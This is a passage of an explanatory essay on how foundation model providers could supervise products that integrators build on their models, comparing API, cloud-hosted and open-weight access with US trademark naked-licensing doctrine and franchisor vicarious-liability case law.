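# How foundation model providers should supervise the products others build on their models

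## Model providers, integrators and the points at which a provider can step in

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop some of the most capable ones. They run their own chatbots on these models and sell access to other businesses, which build products such as a help desk for a bank, software that drafts medical notes, or a teddy bear that talks. The provider is the company that develops the model and gives others access to it. The integrator is the business that builds on the model, and the end user is the person who uses the finished product.

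The provider's model generates the teddy bear's words, even though the provider does not make or sell the toy and may never have heard of it. The integrator has usually agreed to a usage policy, the provider's contractual rules on what customers may do with its models. The provider can often also read what the toy says or cut off its access to the model. How much the provider can do depends on how the integrator accesses the model.

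### One request, there and back

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which much happens outside the model. An employee tells a mental health chatbot at work that she feels overwhelmed. The chatbot's software looks up her recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights. It sends the text to an outside AI service that checks messages for signs of a crisis, and the service flags it. A crisis plan and the surrounding context then go to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up with a formal report on file about a passing moment of stress.

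The employee controls only one sentence in this process. She sees little besides the reply, and she can stop the process only by closing the window.

The integrator, here the employer or a software firm working for it, controls far more. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the app attaches to every request and that end users normally do not see. It chooses the database, the crisis detector and any filters. It can read whatever passes through its own software and block a message before it reaches a model.

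Another company may stand between the app and the model. It could be an intermediary such as a router or gateway, which gives third parties direct access to a provider's model, or a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines. Either one handles the text passing between the app and the model and can stop serving the customer.

A provider does most of its work on a model's behaviour in training, before any request reaches the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a "chain of command" for instructions. Neither integrators nor end users can override the hard rules at the top, which mostly ban behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. They can change a larger set of defaults below those rules, such as tone and format. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls those who build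 on Anthropic's platform "operators", and says the model should respect their reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification. Both companies leave most product decisions to the integrator but keep a short list of behaviours that no integrator can enable. Both also admit that their models do not always behave as intended.

The provider may also run classifiers alongside the model. These programs score text for signs of misuse. The provider can refuse a single request or close the whole account.

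The integrator's software then receives the reply and can filter it, reformat it or act on it. In the chatbot example, the mistake came from the crisis detector, before the language model had received anything. The provider's logs would have shown a request for a kind reply to someone in crisis, followed by a kind reply. The provider might not even have had those logs, because the language model in Neumann and Singh's example is open-weight, so anybody can download it and run it without the provider.

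Real chains can be longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. One path in the data runs from OpenAI to Microsoft to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which reached OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Counting most kinds of supply relationship, the paper found 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 within two steps of Anthropic. The true numbers are surely much higher, since private deals leave no public document and very small start-ups seldom make the news. Roles also overlap, since a cloud company may host other firms' models, train its own and sell finished applications.

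### Three forms of access

An integrator can send requests to a model on the provider's own machines through an API (application programming interface, a connection between two pieces of software). It can also rent the same model from a cloud company. If the provider has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), the integrator can download them and run the model itself.

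| What the provider can do | Own API | Model on a cloud host | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, through safeguards trained into the model | Yes | Yes | Until someone trains them away |
| Filter text going in and out | Yes | Depends on the host | No |
| Log and read text | Yes, unless it has agreed not to | Depends on the host | No |
| Suspend a customer | Yes | Usually the host does it | No |
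| Update or withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, often only through the host | New releases only; old copies keep running |

Through an API, the provider has every power on the list, though it can agree to give some of them up. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use. These may contain prompts and responses, and the company normally keeps them for up to 30 days. With OpenAI's approval, some customers obtain zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. For most of Google's own models, Google Cloud may log prompts when its classifiers detect something suspicious, but by default it exempts customers on a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging.

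Providers disagree about how much customer data they need to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had made 30-day retention a condition for business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of its advanced models, while OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect patterns of misuse without giving up zero retention. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting. A provider that stores nothing else can still refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't go back and read the conversation when somebody complains about a product.

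A model provider's powers to step in differ from one cloud host to another, even for the same family of models. Anthropic's Claude models are a good example.

On Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), model providers cannot access the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For Fable 5 and its two successors, AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic receives none of the text. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing. AWS also acts on violations. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, it can ask a customer to explain its use of a model, and can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not answer. Anthropic's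 influence comes mostly from its terms with AWS, which include a say in which accounts may have zero retention on the newer models.

Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for models it classes as "Advanced AI", and both Google and the provider run automated tools on the logs. Customers who want Fable 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. Google still handles suspensions and also manages rate limits and billing for the Claude models it runs, as Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* explains.

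According to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide for customers of Microsoft's model marketplace, Anthropic operates the Claude service itself, sometimes on its own infrastructure and sometimes on Azure's, and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft provides the marketplace and handles billing. For models that Microsoft hosts itself, including OpenAI's, Microsoft's own systems and staff analyse prompts for breaches of its rules.

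Who can read the text depends on which cloud the model runs in, and the differences look more contractual than technical. If a provider reads flagged traffic on one cloud but cannot see its traffic on another, it has at least partly agreed not to see that traffic, which matters for any later argument about what the provider could have known.

A provider loses nearly all its ways to step in once an integrator has downloaded the model's weights. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a workshop that Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held with GitHub in April 2024. That is a long time ago in this field, but downloaded weights can still be copied and used in the same way. An integrator can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and remove its safeguards in the process. It can also run the model on its own hardware, where the provider cannot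 monitor it. The provider can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone install it or shut down products that others have built on the old one.

The provider can still forbid harmful uses in the licence, but Partnership on AI was not very hopeful about this. Typically only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, enforcement costs money, and the terms are open to different readings. The provider must also find out about breaches without logs. A strict licence may also lead integrators to choose models with looser ones. The workshop assigned the job of enforcing consequences for violations to hosting services and application developers, not to model providers.

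Many integrators rent open-weight models from a host instead of downloading them, which gives the host, rather than the model provider, some control over their use. That control may be lighter than it is for closed models. AWS, for example, retains flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this rule.

### What supervision means

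A provider supervises an integrator in four steps: it sets a standard for the integrator's product, checks whether the product meets it, has the integrator correct a product that fails, and excludes a product that keeps failing. A usage policy alone covers only the first step. For the talking bear, the standard might be that it never discusses weapons or sex with a child. The provider might check this by testing the toy itself or reading its conversations. To correct a failure, the manufacturer might rewrite the system prompt and show that the new one works. To exclude the bear, the provider would suspend the manufacturer's access or permanently revoke it.

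Safeguards trained into the model, by contrast, are present in every product built on it, whether or not the provider knows the product exists. They work on the text the model receives, so a model can refuse to give bomb-making instructions without any information about the app around it. But as OpenAI says of its own models, the assistant rarely has information about the downstream use or the safeguards outside the model. The language model in the workplace chatbot could not have detected that a human resources department was about to open a file. OpenAI therefore treats its specification as covering the model and not the whole product, with usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as further layers. A model's good behavior is thus little evidence of whether anyone is supervising the products built on it.

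Supporting integrators is also separate from supervising them. Providers publish documentation on a model's limits and release safety tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that integrators can use to filter content. Partnership on AI classes this kind of guidance as prevention, monitoring as detection, and enforcement as response. The distinction matters because an integrator can ignore the documentation without the provider finding out. Support is most useful to integrators who already want to build a safe product, while supervision is mainly needed for the others, including those who wrongly believe their product is safe.

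The cloud arrangements fall somewhere in between. When AWS reviews traffic because Anthropic requires it, AWS checks that traffic against a standard and can exclude customers. So a provider can have someone else do part of the supervising. But this review looks for abuse by customers and end users, which is narrower than asking whether a product suits the people it is sold to, so a toy could pass it and still be unsuitable for a four-year-old.

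### What each side knows

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is divided along the supply chain, so that no party has all of it. The provider understands the model's limitations and known failure modes, but not what people will do with it. Integrators adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able than the provider. A firm that uses the finished product, such as a bank, understands its own use best but may not know about faults that the provider or integrator has already identified.

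Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk does not always pass down to the firm that needs it. A company may keep the knowledge to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality; it may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the way several companies' components interact, and appear only once the product is in use. A contract could deal with the first problem and better testing with some of the second, but the third requires someone to examine the assembled product.

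Tracing a fault to its source in an AI system is difficult. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and the alternative components that let an ordinary manufacturer isolate and replace a faulty part. One system's output becomes another's input or training data, often with nothing to show which model produced it. Neumann and Singh find that audits of foundation models mostly measure the model alone or one component at a time, while audits of applications tend to treat the model inside as a black box. Application audits may therefore reveal that something went wrong without revealing why.

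These papers argue from structure and support their arguments with constructed examples. None of them measures how often a provider misses a harm that the integrator could see, or the reverse. Microsoft funded the work by Reed and colleagues, and as a provider, host and integrator it has an interest in where responsibility falls. Still, their account of what providers and integrators each know seems right, and it fits what providers say about their own models.

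The split is not fixed, either. A provider that keeps logs can compare thousands of products and notice a failure that each integrator has seen only once and dismissed. It can also ask an integrator who its users are, but it cannot reliably infer the setting from the text. A question about the safe dose of a painkiller looks much the same in the logs whether a nurse or a twelve-year-old typed it, and the integrator is far more likely to know which of them its product is for.

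## What trademark law requires of owners who license their names

US trademark law requires a company that lets other businesses sell goods under its name to control the quality of those goods. If it doesn't, it may lose its rights to the name. Lawyers call a licence without that control a naked licence. The rule may be a useful comparison for model providers because it obliges one company to supervise another's product, and judges have spent decades working out what counts as supervision.

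### The rule and the reason for it

The rule comes from two sections of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute of 1946. Under section 5, a "related company's" use of a mark is credited to the mark's owner and leaves the mark valid, provided it does not deceive the public. Section 45 defines a related company as anyone whose use of the mark the owner controls "with respect to the nature and quality of the goods or services". A related company need not belong to the owner's corporate group, so an independent baker qualifies if the owner controls the quality of what the baker sells under the mark.

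If the owner has no such control, the licensee's use does not count for the owner. The owner can also lose the mark altogether, even without meaning to give it up. Under section 45, an owner abandons a mark when its conduct, including a failure to act, causes the mark to "lose its significance as a mark". The rationale is that buyers learn nothing useful from a name once unconnected businesses sell goods of varying quality under it, so the owner no longer deserves the exclusive right to it.

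Courts were once stricter about licensing. *Trademark and Franchise Licensing*, a textbook chapter published by Cambridge University Press, describes a 1901 case in which the owner of the name "antiphlogistine" lost it because he had licensed it without transferring the business behind it. Chestek explains in an article for the International Trademark Association that by the 1940s companies were licensing their marks, which caused problems with registration under the old statute. Congress made licensing easier, on the condition that owners control how licensees use their marks.

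The best-known account of a trademark owner's duty to supervise its licensees is the federal appeals court decision in *Dawn Donut Co. v. Hart's Food Stores, Inc.* (2d Cir. 1959). Dawn Donut sold doughnut mix to bakers and let some of them sell the finished doughnuts under the name Dawn. Its position was close to a model provider's, since it made the main ingredient and independent businesses turned it into something for the public. Dawn sued Hart, a grocery chain, for using the same name on its own baked goods. Hart asked the court to cancel Dawn's trademark registrations on the ground that Dawn did not control its bakers.

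All three judges agreed that an owner must take reasonable measures to detect and prevent misleading uses of its mark by licensees. Judge Lumbard, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that shoppers can hardly uncover a deceptive use before it happens and will be slow to notice one afterwards. He thought the only effective protection was to make the owner police its licensees reasonably. The parent who buys a talking bear is in much the same position, because she can't read the system prompt and may not hear most of what the bear says.

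The judges split over whether Dawn had done enough. Some bakers had signed contracts to buy only Dawn's mixes and follow its directions, but the contracts set up no system of inspection. Others had no written agreement about quality. The evidence of actual supervision came from two salesmen who regularly visited their customers. One said he could often watch the baking when he was able to get into the shop, but Judge Lumbard doubted that he knew enough about the mix to judge what he saw. Dawn had also let one baker use Dawn packaging for doughnuts made from another company's mix.

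Two of the judges still upheld the trial court's finding that Dawn had exercised enough control, because Hart had the burden of proof and they did not think the finding clearly wrong. Lumbard dissented on this point. He wanted the trial court to establish whether trained people had inspected the bakeries thoroughly or untrained salesmen had merely looked around, which he thought would hardly satisfy the statute. The classic statement of the duty therefore comes from a case in which the owner kept its mark even though it seems to have done very little to supervise its licensees.

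### Three ways to show control

An owner accused of naked licensing can defend itself by showing that it kept a contractual right to control quality, controlled quality in practice, or reasonably relied on the licensee to do so. The Ninth Circuit considered all three defenses in *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network* (2010).

The Freecycle Network was a non-profit that helped people give away unwanted things through local online groups. In October 2003 Lisanne Abraham started a group in Sunnyvale, California, and asked the network for a logo. Its founder, Deron Beal, told her by email that she could take one from the website, "just don't use it for commercial purposes". Two years later the network ordered the group to stop using the name and got Yahoo, which hosted the group, to shut it down. The group sued, arguing that the network had abandoned its trademarks by never controlling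 how member groups used them. The group won without a trial, even though the judges read the evidence in the network's favour and held the group to the stricter of two possible standards of proof.

The network had no written licence with the group, so it had no contractual right to inspect anything. Beal's email also gave it no power to inspect the group or to end the permission if Abraham broke the one condition.

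In the Seventh Circuit case *Eva's Bridal Ltd. v. Halanick Enterprises, Inc.* (2011), Said and Nancy Ghusein had sold a bridal shop near Chicago to Nayef Ghusein for $10 and, under a written agreement, charged him $75,000 a year to use the name. When the licence expired, he kept using the name but stopped paying. The couple sued him and lost because the agreement gave them no control over how he ran the shop and, as Nancy conceded, they had never tried to exercise any.

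Supervision in practice can make up for a missing clause, as even Lumbard accepted in his dissent, so the Freecycle Network pointed to its standards. It had a rule that items must be free, legal and appropriate for all ages, but local groups did not have to adopt the rule and interpreted it differently. Groups could also rewrite the etiquette guidelines, as Sunnyvale had done. The ban on commercial use had no bearing on quality. The network also cited Yahoo's terms of service, which covered things like spam and harassment, but the Ninth Circuit said those terms applied to every Yahoo group and did not control the quality of the freecycling services.

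A usage policy that only lists forbidden uses has the same weakness. It applies to every customer alike, so it can't set a standard for a good toy or a good medical scribe. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, such a policy would probably not count as quality control, however long it was.

Occasional checks can also be inadequate. *Barcamerica v. Tyfield* (2002), an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that *Trademark and Franchise Licensing* reproduces at length, concerned the name "Leonardo Da Vinci" on wine. Barcamerica owned the mark and licensed it to Renaissance Vineyards, at first for $2,500 and later on exclusive terms with no end date. Neither agreement had a quality clause. The second made the winery solely responsible for any negligence or product liability claims, but that gave Barcamerica no control over the wine's quality.

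Barcamerica's principal, George Barca, said that he had occasionally tasted the wine informally and that he trusted Renaissance's "world famous" winemaker. He did not say when or how often he tasted it, and the winemaker had died. When Barcamerica tried to stop a winery in Vinci, Italy, and its American importer from using the name, the court held that Barcamerica had forfeited its rights to it. The judges noted that wine is a simple product and said they would have expected at least an organised annual tasting of an adequate number of bottles.

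Barcamerica argued that the wine was good, so nobody had been deceived. The court called the wine's quality irrelevant, because Barcamerica had played no meaningful part in maintaining it. A provider makes much the same argument when it defends its supervision by pointing to the lack of complaints about an integrator's product.

That leaves reliance on the licensee. The Ninth Circuit has cited four relationships close enough to justify it:

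- two brothers who had run a restaurant business together for about eight years before dividing it
- a company that made 90% of the parts its licensee sold, and had known the licensee's work for ten years
- sisters who had been in business together for seventeen years
- an owner who worked closely with the licensee's employees, under a licence that would end if certain of them left

Even then, the court said in *FreecycleSunnyvale*, relying on the licensee is not enough by itself. The parts maker had also inspected its licensee's goods periodically, and the licensee had consulted it about changes. A model provider might like that precedent, since it too supplies the product's main component, but it would also need the inspections and the long acquaintance. An integrator that opened an account online last week is much more like the Sunnyvale group than like the sisters.

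### How much control is enough

Trademark law often doesn't require owners to keep much control over the businesses that license their names. Judge Easterbrook wrote in *Eva's Bridal* that the owner's self-interest largely determines how much control is required, and that the nature of the business and its customers' expectations both matter. He saw no need to be more precise because the owners in that case, the Ghuseins, had kept no control at all.

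Other courts have been forgiving. In the restaurant case, *Taco Cabana v. Two Pesos* (1991), the Fifth Circuit excused the brothers from formal inspections because they knew each other's methods and nobody had shown a decline in quality. The Seventh Circuit upheld the Land O'Lakes mark in 1964 because licensed goods had sold for forty years without complaints about quality. In *Exxon v. Oxxford Clothes* (1997), Exxon had let other businesses phase out marks resembling its interlocking XX, under agreements with no quality terms. The Fifth Circuit refused to presume from this that Exxon had abandoned its mark, and required the challenger to prove that the mark had lost its significance. Challengers generally face a heavy burden because they are asking a court to take away property.

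Some owners supervise licensees far more closely than the law requires. The licence in *Authentic Apparel v. United States* (2021) required the government's advance written approval for every product, package and advertisement bearing its marks. Between 2011 and 2014, the government refused 41 of more than 500 requests. The licensee sued, but conceded that the approval terms let the government meet its duty to control quality, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

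*Loss of Trademark Rights from Naked Licensing* (Paul, Kacedon and Tull, 2011) advises owners to write licences that require the licensee to maintain quality, and that let the owner monitor quality and cancel the licence if it falls. It also advises owners to inspect whenever possible. A model provider that sells access through its own API could do all of this with powers it already has.

Calboli (2007), in *The Sunset of "Quality Control" in Modern Trademark Licensing*, argues that quality control is an ambiguous idea, which has made the case law inconsistent. Over the preceding decades, she writes, judges had increasingly upheld licences with minimal control or none, as long as the public was not misled. She opposes a return to strict enforcement because, in her view, the rule harms competition and gives unfair competitors a pretext for frivolous lawsuits. She would allow licensing with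 or without control and have courts ask directly whether the licensed use deceives consumers. In a later chapter, which Marquette University Law School summarised on its website, she proposes that courts look at the actual quality of the goods.

Courts still applied the rule after Calboli's 2007 article, in *FreecycleSunnyvale* and *Eva's Bridal*, but the owners in those cases had exercised no control at all. Courts seem to punish owners fairly reliably for failing to supervise at all, but much less reliably for supervising poorly. If lawmakers copied the rule for AI, a provider might well satisfy it with a few token checks.

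Calboli's alternative would suit AI products in one respect, because it is based on what happened to the buyer rather than on what paperwork the owner kept. But it would also remove the duty to supervise in advance, the only part of trademark law that makes the comparison interesting.

### Whose name is on the product

The trademark duty arises only if the owner lets someone else use its name. Many integrators may never mention the provider, and OpenAI allows the others only a fairly modest mention.

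OpenAI's *Design Guidelines* allow a developer to name the specific model behind an app, if the reference is precise and accurate. The developer may not put a model name in the app's title, or use "GPT" in the name of an app, product or company. Nor may the developer imply that OpenAI endorses the app, display OpenAI's marks more prominently than its own, or put the logo on merchandise. So a toy maker could state on the box which GPT model its bear uses, but it couldn't call the toy GPT Bear or put the logo on it.

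OpenAI has let developers mention its models since at least April 2023, when it published rules that permitted the phrases "powered by GPT-4" and "built on GPT-4", according to the Asia Business Daily's *○○GPT Cannot Be Used... OpenAI Trademark Application Filed*. TheDomains' *OpenAI does not want people using GPT in their product or domain* (2023) reproduced a version from the next month, which allowed "Powered by GPT-4" in an app's description but barred model names from titles because they might confuse end users. DomainGang's *OpenAI is sending "Cease & Desist" letters to providers of #ChatGPT services* reprinted a letter that OpenAI's representatives sent that May to the makers of a product called Site GPT, objecting that the name might imply a partnership or endorsement that did not exist.

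Some of these terms resemble an ordinary trademark licence. OpenAI claims any goodwill that others' use of its marks generates, and it can review that use, require changes, and end its permission at any time. But the review covers how developers display the marks, whereas the Lanham Act concerns the quality of the goods. The closest the guidelines come to a standard for the app itself is a reminder to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

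It's also doubtful that a business needs a licence to say its product is "powered by" a model. US law generally lets a business name a component truthfully without the owner's permission, and without a licence the owner has no licensee to supervise. The argument that a licence exists is stronger where a provider lends its brand. Under OpenAI's *Plugin terms*, for instance, the company may supply developers with names and logos to promote their apps. OpenAI's rights in the letters "GPT" are less certain, since the US trademark office refused to register them, as Notebookcheck reported.

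Even a name on the box matters only if buyers take it as a sign of quality. In Dawn's case, the Second Circuit found no evidence that shoppers anywhere in New York took the name on baked goods to mean that the baker had used Dawn's mix. OpenAI is surely far better known than Dawn's doughnut mix, and its worry about confusing end users suggests that it expects its names to affect what people believe.

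A parent who sees a toy bear described as "powered by GPT" might conclude that the bear will be clever, or that OpenAI has checked it. If she concludes only that it will be clever, the phrase is accurate and no one has misled her. But if many parents believe OpenAI has checked the bear, the company is lending its reputation to a product it may never have examined, and the trademark comparison becomes much stronger. A consumer survey could show what parents believe.

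### Who benefits when an owner loses its mark

Judges justify the rule as a protection for the public, but no member of the public invoked it in these four cases. In two of them, rival users of the name invoked it, namely Hart in one and the winery from Vinci and its importer in the other. In the other two, licensees invoked it so that they could keep using a name for free. Astrachan (2020), in *The Public Policy Argument Against Trademark Licensee Estoppel and Naked Licensing*, notes that federal courts have sometimes barred licensees from challenging the owner's rights in this way. Such a bar seems fair between the two businesses, but it is a loss for the public because the licensee knows better than almost anyone whether the owner ever inspected.

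Forfeiture of the trademark, the main sanction in trademark law, does not compensate injured customers. None of the four cases involved an injured customer, but anyone who had been hurt would have had to rely on other law, such as the rules on a licensor's liability for defective goods. Forfeiture also doesn't improve the product or take it off the market. After the Ghuseins lost, Nayef could go on trading as Eva's Bridal, and nobody had gained any power to supervise him. Forfeiture would not fix a dangerous toy built on a model or cut off the toy's access to the model, which are the most useful responses.

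The sanction might also do a provider little harm. Lumbard would have limited any cancellation to Dawn's mark on finished baked goods, unless the trial court found some misuse of the mark on the bags of mix. By the same logic, a provider that neglected its integrators could lose its exclusive right to the name on their products but keep it for its own chatbot and API. It could avoid even that risk by forbidding integrators to use the name, which would not make any of the products safer.

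### Consistency and safety

Trademark law requires the quality of licensed products to be consistent, but not high. The Ghuseins argued that they did not need to supervise Nayef because he kept high standards. Easterbrook replied that the law is concerned with consistency, and that Kentucky Fried Chicken has a valid mark even though the Michelin guide has never given it a star. Customers at any outlet know what to expect. A toy maker's products would be consistent in this sense even if every bear gave children the same bad advice.

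Consistency is also hard to define across products as varied as a bank's help desk and a teddy bear. Sharing a model doesn't make them alike. The Ghuseins relied on a similar overlap, arguing that their shop and Nayef's carried dresses by the same designers. Easterbrook replied that other shops could carry those dresses too, and that Safeway could not license its name to a corner grocery and give up all control just because both stock Coca-Cola and Wheaties.

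The best way to bring safety into the rule is through customers' expectations. Courts ask whether the owner controls the goods enough for them to meet the expectations its mark creates, and parents expect a toy to be safe. The amount of inspection required can also vary. The Freecycle Network argued that it needed less control because its services posed no danger to the public. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide this, since the network had no controls to assess, but it accepted that the necessary amount of policing differs from case to case. The network's argument implies that dangerous products need more inspection. That seems right for AI products too, whether or not they carry the provider's name.

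A provider that wanted its name to stand for safety could instead offer a certification mark. The U.S. Code recognises these marks, which other businesses use to show that their goods have a certain quality, accuracy or other characteristic. A badge meaning "tested for conversation with under-fives" would give parents much more information than "powered by". But a provider may decline to offer such a badge, and the makers of the worst toys would have little reason to apply for one.

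### A bear that names its model and a bear that hides it

Suppose two companies make talking teddy bears using the same model through the same API, with equally careless system prompts. One prints the model's name on the box, while the other keeps it secret. Trademark reasoning would, at most, require the provider to supervise the first company. Yet children hear the same sort of thing from both bears, and the provider can refuse requests from either company or suspend it.

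The secrecy leaves the second bear's buyers worse off. Easterbrook observed that shoppers learn from a trademark "whom to blame" when a product falls short. A parent who doesn't know whose model is inside can't report the problem to the provider or avoid other toys built on the same model. If providers had to supervise only products that carry their name, they would have a reason to prefer integrators who don't disclose whose model they use.

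Mandatory disclosure would remove that incentive. Kakao, a South Korean internet company, took this approach with its Karlo model. Its *Brand guide* banned the model's name from product names but required developers to use the words "Powered by Karlo", so that end users would know whose technology was in the product. A law could require such a label on every product and oblige the provider to supervise the products that carried it. But every product built on the model would then carry the label, so the duty would really be based on supplying the model.

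There is still some reason to treat the two bears differently. The first maker used the provider's reputation to sell its toy, perhaps with the provider's encouragement, and a parent who paid more because of the name has a complaint that the second parent doesn't. (If the name on the box is false, for example because a reseller passed off another model as the provider's, the complaint is mainly against whoever lied.) So use of the name can strengthen a provider's duty, particularly if the provider supplied logos or joint marketing. But it can't be the reason for any duty the provider has towards the child with the other bear.

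Lumbard's practical argument covers both children better. The company upstream should take reasonable steps to inspect the product because it can do so and the public can't. He was writing about names, but his argument depends mostly on who can check the product. The argument is much stronger for a provider that runs the model on its own API than for one whose weights an integrator has downloaded. Following it also carries a risk for providers, because a franchisor that controls its outlets closely may be held liable for what goes wrong in them.

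## How far control makes a franchisor liable for its franchisees

A franchisor lets independent businesses trade under its name and follow its methods in return for fees. It has a reason to control them, because a trademark owner that exercises no control over quality can lose its mark. But it also has a reason to limit that control under agency law, which deals with people who act on another's behalf. A business that controls how another does its work may have to pay for the other's wrongs, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability, and the usual example is an employer who has to pay for a crash its delivery driver caused.

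A model provider that keeps its name off other companies' products risks franchisor-style liability only if it controls those companies too closely. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to supervise the makers of talking bears. Whether that is good advice depends on how much control a provider can exercise before courts hold it liable.

### Trademark control and agency

In 1969 William Oberlin paid a company called Marlin $28,000 to become a distributor of a portable telephone. By November he had learned that the local telephone company had no numbers available for it. He sued for fraud, and his widow continued the case after he died. The trial court had no jurisdiction over Marlin, so she had to pursue the phone's manufacturer and its parent company, SCM, whose trademark Marlin had used in its advertising. She argued that the Lanham Act required SCM to supervise Marlin, and that this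 duty made Marlin SCM's agent.

In *Oberlin v. Marlin American Corp.* (1979), the Seventh Circuit held that a trademark owner's duty to supervise a licensee does not "automatically" make the owner answerable for the licensee under state law. The court said that the purpose of the Lanham Act is to protect the integrity of trademarks, "not to create a federal law of agency", and that the duty to supervise extends only as far as uniform quality requires. The judges gave no weight to a contract clause that called Marlin an independent contractor. They looked at how the companies actually dealt with each other, and found that approving contract forms and advertisements was less constant and detailed than a principal's control over an agent.

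The word "automatically" implies that a trademark owner could still be liable if it exercises more control than trademark law requires. State courts have had to decide how much more control makes an owner liable.

### Control over the part of the business that caused the harm

Harvey Pierce worked at an Arby's restaurant in Madison, Wisconsin, on work release from the county jail. In June 1999 he walked off the job, crossed the street to a Wal-Mart parking lot and shot his former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones, before killing himself. Jones died and Kerl was permanently disabled. She and Jones's estate claimed that the restaurant's owner had supervised Pierce negligently and that Arby's, the franchisor, was vicariously liable.

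Arby's contract with the owner gave it a good deal of control. The owner had to follow its manual strictly and buy from suppliers on its list. Arby's could inspect the premises, test the food, and end the licence if the owner failed to fix a breach within ten days. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.*, Justice Sykes (2004) held for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that these powers were not enough to make Arby's liable. Under the instrumentality test, a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the specific aspect of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Here that aspect was the supervision of staff, which Arby's had left to the owner and had no right to take over.

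Vicarious liability is supposed to encourage safety, because a business that controls the work can make it safer. Sykes thought this reason was weaker for a franchisor, because it is often far away and does not manage the outlet day to day. That is a good reason to treat Arby's leniently, but it would be a weaker reason to be lenient with a model provider that can block a talking toy bear's next sentence.

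The test is easy to apply to a shooting across the street, but harder when the food itself causes the harm. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Franchisors Case Analysis* (2003), written about an earlier appeal in the same case, considered one judge's hypothetical about food poisoning and found the majority opinion unclear. One part of the opinion suggested that a franchisor would be liable for defects in product quality, which all food franchisors control closely. But even then, the article pointed out, Arby's could only have terminated the agreement if the owner failed to fix the problem.

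Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether franchisors are liable for the food their franchisees serve. In a Georgia case that Sykes cites, a customer caught hepatitis A from tainted food at a Schlotzsky's restaurant, and the franchisor won even though it had set mandatory standards for preparing food. In Oregon, a customer sued McDonald's after biting into a sapphire in a Big Mac. The trial court dismissed her claim because a franchisee, 3K Restaurants, owned the restaurant. The Oregon Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Miller v. McDonald's Corp.* (Warren, 1997) and allowed the claim to go to a jury.

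Warren distinguished between setting standards for a franchisee and controlling its daily operations. He compared two earlier cases from other states. A Shell dealer only had to do mechanical work in a workmanlike manner, which is a standard. A Hilton Inn had to follow a manual covering everything from cleaning rooms to taking group bookings, which could amount to control. McDonald's was closer to Hilton, because it prescribed precise methods for handling food, sent inspectors and could cancel the franchise. A jury could therefore find that McDonald's had the right to control its franchisee's food handling, which was how the sapphire got into the burger.

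Sykes thought that *Miller* went against the prevailing view of ordinary franchise standards, although it focused on the part of the business that caused the harm. The Oregon Court of Appeals has not treated every detailed franchise manual as control. In *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2009), Domino's won without a trial.

The distinction between standards and methods is still a useful warning for a provider that writes detailed rules. A rule that the toy must not discuss weapons with children is a standard, but a compulsory system prompt that dictates how the toy must answer is closer to a method. An injured child's lawyer would certainly argue that it is one.

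### Control over the people who do the work

In California's leading case, Taylor Patterson sued Domino's and one of its franchisees, a company owned by Daniel Poff. Patterson served customers at the franchise and said that an assistant manager, Renee Miranda, had groped her and made lewd comments.

In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Domino's without a trial, even though the company watched Poff's store fairly closely. Domino's area leader, Claudia Lee, testified that she visited every two weeks and placed telephone orders to check the food and service. Other inspectors came four times in a year. Domino's could also track certain sales through a computer system that Poff had to buy. The majority held that a franchisor is liable for what a franchisee's employees do only if it has kept or assumed a general right of control over matters such as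 hiring, supervision, discipline, firing and day-to-day behaviour at work. Poff had hired Patterson himself, written his own harassment policy and suspended Miranda.

The justices disagreed about a remark Lee made after Patterson complained. According to Poff, Lee told him he had to "get rid of this guy". The majority treated this as advice because Lee made no threat and Poff went ahead with his own investigation.

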